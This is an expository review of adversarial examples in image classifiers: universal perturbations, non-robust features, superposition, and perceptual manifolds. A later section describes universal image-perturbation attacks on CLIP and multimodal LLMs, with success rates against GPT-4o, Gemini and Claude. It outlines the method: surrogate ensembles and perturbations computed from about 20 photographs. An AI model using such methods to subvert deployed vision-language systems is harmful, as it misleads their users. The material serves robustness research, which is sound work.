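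Training a network against separate perturbations for each image also helps protect it against universal perturbations. Robust accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given limit, so accuracy under any universal perturbation within that limit can't be lower. Training against universal perturbations alone is an easier goal, but it leaves the network vulnerable to attacks designed for individual images.

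### Why one direction crosses many boundaries

The shortest path from an image to its decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool estimates the direction of this path, called the normal, for each image. If the normals at different images were unrelated, a perturbation suited to one image would work no better on another than a random perturbation.

By the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, to reach the decision boundary, a random perturbation of an ImageNet picture has to be about 388 times as long as the shortest perturbation that gets there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 for most images, so the boundary is only about 50 away. Their universal perturbations have a length of 2,000, which is about 40 times the length of one made for a single image but only a tenth of what a random one would need.

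They suspected that the normals have a lot in common. To check this, they computed the normals at many images for CaffeNet, scaled them to the same length, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix measure how strongly the normals line up with each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values fell quickly, whereas they decline slowly for randomly chosen directions because no direction is special. Most normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images.

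The researchers tested this with a random perturbation made up only of the 100 strongest directions. They applied it to images they hadn't used to find the directions. All three perturbations in the table have a Euclidean length of 2,000.

| Perturbation | Fooling rate on CaffeNet |
|---|---|
| Random direction among all possible images | 10% |
| Random direction in the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
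| Computed by the algorithm | 85% |

A rough calculation gives about the same figure for the subspace. In 100 dimensions, about a tenth of a random perturbation's length points along any given normal. For a perturbation of length 2,000, that is 200, or four times the distance of 50 to the boundary. But half of all random directions point away from the boundary, and some of the rest point only slightly towards it. If the boundaries were flat and the normals lay entirely inside the subspace, the perturbation would fool about 40% of the images. Neither assumption is quite true, so the close match with 38% is partly luck. In the full space, the same calculation gives a typical movement of only 5 towards the boundary. The 10% of images that changed label anyway probably had two nearly tied classes.

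The gap between 38% and 85% comes from choosing a good direction within the subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried summing the separate perturbations for many images, which did much worse than the algorithm at the same length. The algorithm does better because it skips images on which v already fools the classifier.

The subspace explains why a few hundred sample images are enough, since an attacker only has to search a limited number of directions. It doesn't explain why training produces such similar normals. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a follow-up study by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group that compared flat boundaries with curved ones. The study found that boundaries curving in the same directions around many images explain universal perturbations better than flat ones do.

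### A few dominant labels

A linear classifier with two classes is the extreme case, because its decision boundary has the same normal everywhere. The perturbation that moved the four-pixel image in the first section from class A to class B lowers every image's score by 0.2. It can move many images from A to B, but it pushes images already in B further from the boundary, so if the two classes are equally common, the fooling rate can't exceed 50%.

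ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a perturbation that made a network call every picture a parrot would change about 99.9% of the labels. The perturbations that the algorithm found work in a similar way, although it had no target labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the wrong label that most of its pictures received. The arrows formed separate groups, and in each group nearly all pointed to the same label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

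Another explanation is that the perturbation itself looks like one of these classes to the network. A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes perturbations that some of them had designed to make networks label every picture "sea lion". People can see shapes like sea lions in these perturbations. The researchers also measured how closely the network's output for an altered picture correlated with its output for the picture alone and for the perturbation alone. The universal perturbation influenced the output more than the picture did, while perturbations made for one image had less influence than the picture.

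On this view, the perturbation is a pattern that the network recognises, and the photograph acts as background noise. This is compatible with the geometric account, since a pattern that resembles one class should push most images in similar directions. But if the photographs are only noise, an attacker shouldn't need particular ones to compute the perturbation, which is a prediction that geometry alone doesn't make so clearly.

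### Computing a perturbation from few images or none

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, reduced the number of images by attacking a layer inside the network instead of the final label. If φ(x) is the output of that layer, a small perturbation changes it by approximately

φ(x + v) − φ(x) ≈ J(x)v

where the Jacobian matrix J(x) records how fast each output changes with each pixel. They looked for the v within the size limit that produced the largest total change over a small batch of images. This v is called a singular vector of the combined matrix. The Lipschitz constants that Szegedy and colleagues calculated limit how much a layer can magnify a change to any input, and a singular vector gives the direction in which it magnifies most around real photographs.

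Storing the matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead started from a trial vector and repeatedly multiplied it by the matrix and its transpose, which software can do without writing out the matrix. With the same maximum-norm limit of 10, they reached a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19 from 64 images and 56% from only 16. They estimate that the 2016 algorithm needed about 3,000 images for similar rates. Their best rates were lower on VGG-16 (52%) and ResNet-50 (44%).

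Many of their perturbations were full of fine edges and resembled the images that most strongly activate edge-detecting units in a network's early layers. The researchers suggest that different networks all learn to detect edges, so a pattern of false edges should confuse most of them. The perturbations transferred between their networks, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

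Other methods use no photographs. The earliest searched for a pattern that produces the strongest possible response in every layer, so that it would overwhelm the features of any real picture. The table compares several methods using figures collected in a survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Images needed | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016 | ImageNet | 77.8% | 84.0% |
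| Best direct search, 2021 | ImageNet | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Strongest response, 2017 | none | 43.6% | – |
| Strongest response, improved, 2018 | none | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| Direct search, 2020 | photographs from another collection | 91.6% | 79.9% |
| Direct search, 2021 | artificial jigsaw patterns | 86.8% | 65.4% |

The prediction holds up fairly well, although the content of the images still matters for some networks. Against VGG-19, unrelated photographs worked almost as well as ImageNet pictures, and even jigsaw patterns beat the original algorithm. Against ResNet-152, performance dropped by about 25 points when jigsaw patterns replaced ImageNet pictures.

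The strongest methods in the table are also simpler than the 2016 algorithm. They treat the perturbation like the weights of a network and train it by gradient descent on batches of images. An alternative is to train a second network to turn random numbers into perturbations. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in another survey, point out that such a generator learns a family of universal perturbations. One version penalizes perturbations with similar effects, to keep the generator from producing the same pattern every time.

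A perturbation that causes errors in every class is easy to notice once people start using the classifier. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, made perturbations designed to cause errors in some classes but not the rest. For a CIFAR-10 network, they targeted aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. Accuracy on these classes fell from 90.86% to 9.40%, while accuracy on the other five fell only from 92.44% to 82.20%.

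A perturbation computed from images of only some classes can also fool a classifier on the others. On CIFAR-100, a perturbation computed from images of five chosen classes reduced accuracy by 63.20 points on those classes and by 53.67 points on the other 95. To limit the damage to the other 95, the researchers had to include images from both groups and penalise errors on the classes outside the chosen five. Accuracy then fell by 48.80 points on the chosen classes and 17.31 on the others. This selective attack is weaker, but it shows that class boundaries are not so closely aligned that a perturbation has to cross them all.

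### One perturbation for many vision-language models

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) sought a single perturbation that would work on images, datasets and models not used to create it, and on tasks it was not designed for. They attacked CLIP models, which can classify a picture by choosing the class name whose numerical representation is closest to the picture's. Many vision-language models use a CLIP model to process images.

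X-Transfer uses up to 64 surrogate CLIP models. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so it picks a small group each time, favouring the models that the current perturbation fools least and those it has rarely picked. It then adjusts the perturbation to move the numbers these models produce for each altered picture away from those for the original. The researchers tested the resulting perturbation, limited to 12/255, on nine other CLIP models. They report the share of the original accuracy that was lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

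| Surrogates available | Average loss on eight image collections | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

The best earlier method averaged 51.6%. Adding surrogates helped, but each addition helped less. The choice of pictures again made little difference. With 16 surrogates, the average loss fell only from 69.2% to 65.4% when the researchers computed the perturbation on a different photograph collection instead of ImageNet.

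The perturbation also disrupted four open vision-language models, although it wasn't designed to affect written answers. On one set of photographs, a standard score for caption quality fell by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 share a CLIP image model, as do OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, yet the losses differ widely within each pair, so the rest of the system evidently affects how much the perturbation degrades the answer.

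Many of these perturbations look like buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense text. The researchers hadn't expected this, because the attack had no target and untargeted perturbations usually look meaningless. Perturbations made with CLIP models trained on satellite pictures look like satellite pictures. Both observations support the view that a universal perturbation contains features from a model's training data. But some of the models matched the building-like patterns to phrases about cheese, so the features they detect aren't the same ones people see.

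Other researchers have extended the idea to new kinds of input. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that compare several pictures at once, and reports success rates of about 70% even with either of two defences in place. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed image perturbation with a fixed replacement word in the accompanying text.

The hardest version of the task is to make commercial models describe any picture as if it were one chosen picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 100 target pictures. For each target, they used public image models as surrogates to compute one perturbation from 20 photographs, limited it to 16/255, and tested it on 30 other photographs. Each commercial model described the altered photograph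 and the target, and the attack counted as a success if a language model gave the two descriptions a similarity score above 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for individual images, tested on those images | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| Designed for individual images, tested on new ones | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Earlier universal method, tested on new images | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
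| New universal method, tested on new images | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

A perturbation made for one photograph is nearly useless on another, even when the target is the same. Lu and colleagues improved on the earlier universal method partly by matching several views of the target at once instead of one random crop. They also started each search from a perturbation they had prepared on many other targets, which raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 52.0% to 61.7%.

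The number of photographs used to compute the perturbation mattered more here than in the work on ordinary classifiers. With too few, the perturbation overfits, which can be detected only by testing it on new photographs. For GPT-4o, a perturbation computed from two photographs succeeded on 95.0% of the photographs used to compute it but on 9.0% of new ones. With 20, the figures were 85.5% and 61.7%.

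The similarity threshold is lenient. Lu and colleagues also gave each target three keywords and counted how many appeared in GPT-4o's description of the altered photograph. At least one appeared in 52.0% of cases, and all three appeared in only 9.9%. The perturbation often made GPT-4o mention something from the target picture, such as a cat, but rarely made it describe the whole picture.

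## Training on images whose labels look wrong

Some universal perturbations contain patterns that networks treat much like real objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly that many adversarial perturbations work because they alter faint patterns that really help predict the right label. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. On this account, the weakness comes partly from the data, not only from the linear behaviour of networks or the large number of pixels.

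### Useful features and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They shift and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

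It is robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

average of [min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The table gives two invented features, each equal to 1 or −1 on ordinary images.

| Feature | Matches the label | Usefulness | Largest change an attacker can make | Usefulness under attack |
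|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 80% of images | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Fur texture | 95% of images | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |

Fur texture predicts the class better than ear shape on ordinary images, so a network trained for accuracy will rely mainly on texture. An attack makes the texture match the wrong class. A network that used only ear shape would be much harder to fool, but its test accuracy would be 80% instead of 95%.

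In Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account, the attacker exploits directions that carry little or no information about the class. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, however, perturbations contain real information about the class, and a new network should be able to learn from them.

### Learning "cat" from pictures of dogs

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and used PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as that class. They then added the altered image to a new training set with the target class as its label. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat", although people would still see a dog.

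They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with the right labels. In a second version, instead of choosing targets at random, they gave each class the label of the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

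| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned patterns that are useless on ordinary images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have been close to the 10% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows that not all adversarial examples are meaningless quirks of one network. Overfitting to the training images is also an unlikely explanation, because the patterns helped on images that neither network had trained on.

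The two invented features show why fixed relabelling is the harder test. If the new labels are random, neither feature is correlated with them before the attack. The attack moves ear shape by 0.1 towards the new label and fur texture by 2, so their average agreement with the label rises from 0 to 0.1 and 2 respectively. Ear shape, the robust feature, now agrees weakly with the new label, so the new network could learn something correct from it.

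Now suppose we relabel every cat as "dog" and every dog as "cat". Agreement between ear shape and the new label starts at −0.6, and the attack can raise it only to −0.5. For fur texture, the attack raises agreement from −0.9 to 1.1. A network that learns from ear shape learns the rule backwards and will get most ordinary images wrong. To get most of them right, it has to rely on fur texture strongly enough to outweigh what it has learned from ear shape.

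Ilyas and colleagues checked which kind of feature their CIFAR-10 network had learned by also testing it with the test labels changed according to the fixed rule. The network matched 16.2% of the changed labels and 43.7% of the correct ones, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from what the pictures showed.

A control experiment made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features for the attack to alter. A new network trained on these images matched 65.5% of the changed labels and only 5.8% of the right ones. It had learned to recognise the pictures but give them the wrong names, as a person would. Wrong labels and small perturbations are therefore not enough to produce the effect.

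### Filtering out the fragile patterns

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They ran each training image through an adversarially trained network and recorded the numbers in the last layer before the output. They then started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced nearly the same numbers. They added the altered image to a "robustified" training set with the first image's label. This image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting image has no connection with the label.

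They trained a network on the robustified images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives robust accuracy for two limits on the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

| Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
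| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it was far more robust than the first. This shows that the vulnerability of an ordinarily trained network depends at least partly on its training data. As a check, the researchers built a similar dataset using an ordinary network in place of the robust one. A network trained on it reached a test accuracy of 87.68% but had almost no robustness.

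The gap between the last two rows suggests that the filtering was incomplete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with maximum-norm attacks. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks also affected other networks trained in the same way, and they take this as a sign that non-robust features had returned.

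A possible reason is that robust features consist partly of fragile ones. A cat's face is a large pattern, but it includes whiskers, which are small and easy to disturb. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* by training networks on relabelled images and evaluating them on robustified ones. If the two kinds of feature were separate, networks trained with fixed relabelling should have scored below chance. On nine ImageNet classes, they scored between 21.8% and 25.4%, where chance was 11.1%. On CIFAR-10, most scores were only slightly above chance.

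Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns people can recognise, but their test assumes that robustified images contain only robust features. If non-robust features remain in those images, as Crawford and colleagues found, they could account for some of the score.

### The link with transfer

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns should cause both to misclassify the image.

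Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-relabelling data made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each design normally and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that were more accurate after training on the relabelled data were also fooled more often.

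The hypothesis predicts this, but five designs are a small sample. Some designs may also process images more like a ResNet-50 does, which could raise both numbers whether or not the shared patterns come from the data.

### The 2019 debate

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several responses to the paper, with replies from Ilyas's group. In one response, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the result for random relabelling could come from robust features, like the 0.1 for ear shape. He took ten simple features from a robust linear model and trained a linear classifier on them, using the relabelled images. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set with random relabelling, but only 6.81% with fixed relabelling, which is below chance.

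So part of the 63.3% may come from robust features, and a more complex classifier might have found more of them. (Goh compares his 23.5% with 88%, the figure for restricted ImageNet.) Goh found no such leakage with fixed relabelling and considered it plausible that non-robust features explain most of that result. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed fixed relabelling partly to deal with this problem.

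Another of Goh's comments, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), showed a gap in the definitions. Adding a fragile, meaningless pattern to a robust feature such as ear shape can produce a combined feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed but replied that such features can't explain the experiment. An attack would change only the meaningless part, so the new network would learn to associate the ear shape with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

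Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images have not been perturbed. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong and trained a new network on them, using the first network's wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

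Wallace argued that the mistakes reveal how the first network makes decisions, so the second can partly copy it. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the second network copies the first, but argued that it does so by learning useful features. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates frogs with green backgrounds, the second can learn the same association, which often helps it recognize real frogs. They also noted that copying alone can't explain why another set of adversarial examples, made by Preetum Nakkiran, taught a new network almost nothing useful.

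Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that would fool one network but not others. He trained ten additional networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design and searched for a perturbation that minimised

loss(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target label t. The second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label y. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary PGD perturbations. In the table, "changed labels" are test labels altered by the same rule as the training labels.

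| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | New network's accuracy, right labels | New network's accuracy, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images learned to recognize what they showed but gave it the wrong labels. This rules out the strongest reading of the 2019 paper, that every adversarial example uses a pattern that helps predict the label. It also supports the link between transfer and useful features, since the perturbations that rarely transferred also lacked useful features.

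The PGD rows weaken Engstrom and colleagues' argument that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones, which relied on comparing 43.7% with 16.2%. With Nakkiran's maximum-norm PGD perturbations, the new network matched the changed labels more often than the right ones, so the preference depends on the attack and perhaps on the network.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which the data have no fragile patterns. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training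 after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability here came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing faults such as overfitting won't remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from such features, or that the data are the only cause.

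### Other ways of training

The relabelling experiments all use supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features would also help networks that learn without labels. They considered contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion training, which teaches it to remove noise.

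They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, trained networks on each version, and added a simple linear classifier to test what the networks had learned. They then divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and supervised training was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

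Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised training and contain little real information about the images. The experiment rules out the idea that these features are as broadly useful as visible shapes, but it doesn't contradict the original claim that they predict labels. Li and colleagues extracted the features from a supervised network, and a method that never sees labels is unlikely to learn faint patterns that are useful mainly for predicting labels. Networks trained by the other methods may have different non-robust features.

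### Measuring the share of "bugs"

By 2019, it was clear that some adversarial examples use predictive patterns and others don't. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They call the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network.

For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They measured how much the average output of these four changed when the input was the altered image instead of the original, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation affected only the attacked network, so the example is a bug. A score of 1 means the other networks' output changed as much as it would if the picture really showed the other class.

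The next table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a score below 0.10. The last column is for sharpness-aware training, which is designed to find weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| Limit per colour value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 3.8% |
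| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

Bugs were common among very small perturbations but very rare in attacks on the ordinary network at the standard limit of 8/255. PGD seems to use predictive patterns once the limit is large enough for it to change them. In the adversarially trained network, these patterns were harder to alter, and bugs remained common up to much larger limits.

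Sharpness-aware training reduced the number of bugs but didn't make the features more robust. Changing the features took an average maximum-norm perturbation of 0.013 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This supports the idea that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses.

Bugs were also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to ordinary PGD examples and to bugs made with Nakkiran's method. The network still gave the PGD examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave the bugs that label only 3.9% of the time, and usually went back to the right answer.

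The scores depend on the assumption that any perturbation affecting several networks uses a feature of the data. But networks of the same design could also share a weakness that comes from the design, and this method would count that weakness as a feature.

### Features that overlap inside the network

Research on how networks store information suggests that one such shared weakness is superposition, in which a layer assigns each feature a direction in the space of its units' values and lets the directions overlap. This allows a layer with 512 units to represent more than 512 features. It works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom interfere much.

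If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction scaled to length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Interference is the sum of the other features' contributions to a reading. Suppose the direction for "cat" has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 40 other directions. An ordinary picture that contains two of those features, each at strength 1, adds 0.2 to the cat reading, and the network can learn to filter out readings below 0.3. An attacker who raises each of the 40 features by only 0.1 adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which exceeds that threshold.

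In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both, which suggests that each affects the other.

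Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis instead applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features, to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Its errors were smaller on adversarially trained networks, as expected if their features overlap less. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD examples activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable, because the researchers couldn't change superposition directly.

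Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the relabelling experiment. A perturbation towards "cat" would consist of many small, useful features that overlap with "cat" inside the network, and a new network could learn from these features. They didn't test this.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) created a task in which they could calculate the right answer even after an attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the right class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. With fewer dimensions than classes, the network represented features in overlapping directions,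 which is called superposition, and became vulnerable. PGD found almost exactly the perturbations predicted from those overlaps. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, even if the data contain no fragile patterns.

On the same task, attacks transferred between networks more often when the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

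This weakens the inference from transfer to non-robust features. Correlations in the data can lead networks to overlap their features in the same way. A perturbation that exploits the overlap will then transfer even though it contains no pattern that predicts the label. Either this overlap or non-robust features could explain the five-design comparison and the scores of Crawford and colleagues. The fixed-relabelling result is stronger evidence for non-robust features, because the new network has to learn something from the perturbations that works on ordinary images.

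Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between the ten classes to predict how an attack pushing an image from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight. With two dimensions in the narrow layer, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but test accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, test accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded against these more accurate networks, so overlap between the classes in the final layer can't be the whole explanation. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments didn't measure it.

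## How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Superposition concerns how a network stores features in its layers. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues looked at input space instead. Imagine every possible image, including all those that look like static, and collect the ones that a network confidently labels "cat". They call this collection the network's perceptual manifold for cats. If p_c(x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x, the perceptual manifold is the set

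{x : p_c(x) ≥ p₀}

for some threshold p₀, which was 80% in their ImageNet experiments. They argue that adversarial examples exist because this set extends through nearly the whole of image space, so a picture of a dog always has a "cat" image close by.

### Sampling and measuring the set

Such a set contains too many images to list, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it. They started each sample from an image of random pixels, followed the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", and stopped when that probability reached the threshold. Along the way, they reset any pixel that left the range from black to white. This is a targeted attack that starts from noise and has no limit on the size of the change. For CIFAR-10, they used up to a million samples.

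They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. The eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix give the variance along a series of perpendicular directions, one for each number in the image. The participation ratio combines them:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where D is the count of numbers in an image. With four numbers per image and variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it is 10²/42, or about 2.4. Four equal variances would give 4, and a single non-zero variance would give 1.

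| Network | Numbers per image | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Nearly all the samples look like noise to people, except for some from the most robust networks. One of these networks, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its participation ratios for these classes were only 140, 133 and 80.

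Salvatore and colleagues also sampled images that a CLIP model matched to a written description, such as "a photo of a bedroom". As a control, they replaced the description with a string of random letters. The random letters gave about the same dimension as the real descriptions, and their samples looked like the same kind of noise.

### Why a set with many dimensions is close to every image

In a room, a random point can miss a stretched thread in two directions, but it can miss a sheet that reaches from wall to wall in only one. Salvatore and colleagues apply the same idea to images. They model a class as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. For each pixel, the random image and the centre of the ellipsoid are two independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. Along its own d directions, a large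 ellipsoid already reaches the image. In the other D − d directions it has no width, so the gap remains:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6

A second term applies if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image along its own directions. In the paper's simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose.

For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a squared distance of 510 for a set with 10 dimensions, 470 for 250 dimensions and 2 for 3,060. The last is a Euclidean distance of 1.4, less than the 1.74 that an attacker can reach by changing every number in the image by 8/255. So if the model is right, an attacker can reach an ordinary network's set for any class from almost any image.

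The model works less well for robust networks. A squared distance of 470 is a distance of about 22, more than twelve times as far as the attacker can move an image, and even the best of these networks fail on over a quarter of test images. But an attacker only has to cross the nearest boundary, without needing a confident answer for one chosen class, so the distance to a perceptual manifold can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

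### Two predictions and some doubts

Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. They found, as predicted, that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions and that sets with fewer dimensions are further from a random image. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from noise and correlated closely with them. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

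These correlations don't show that a high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training stops small changes from raising a network's confidence in a wrong class, and this alone could make the sets harder to reach and less spread out. Nobody trained the 18 networks to have lower-dimensional sets. A stronger test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

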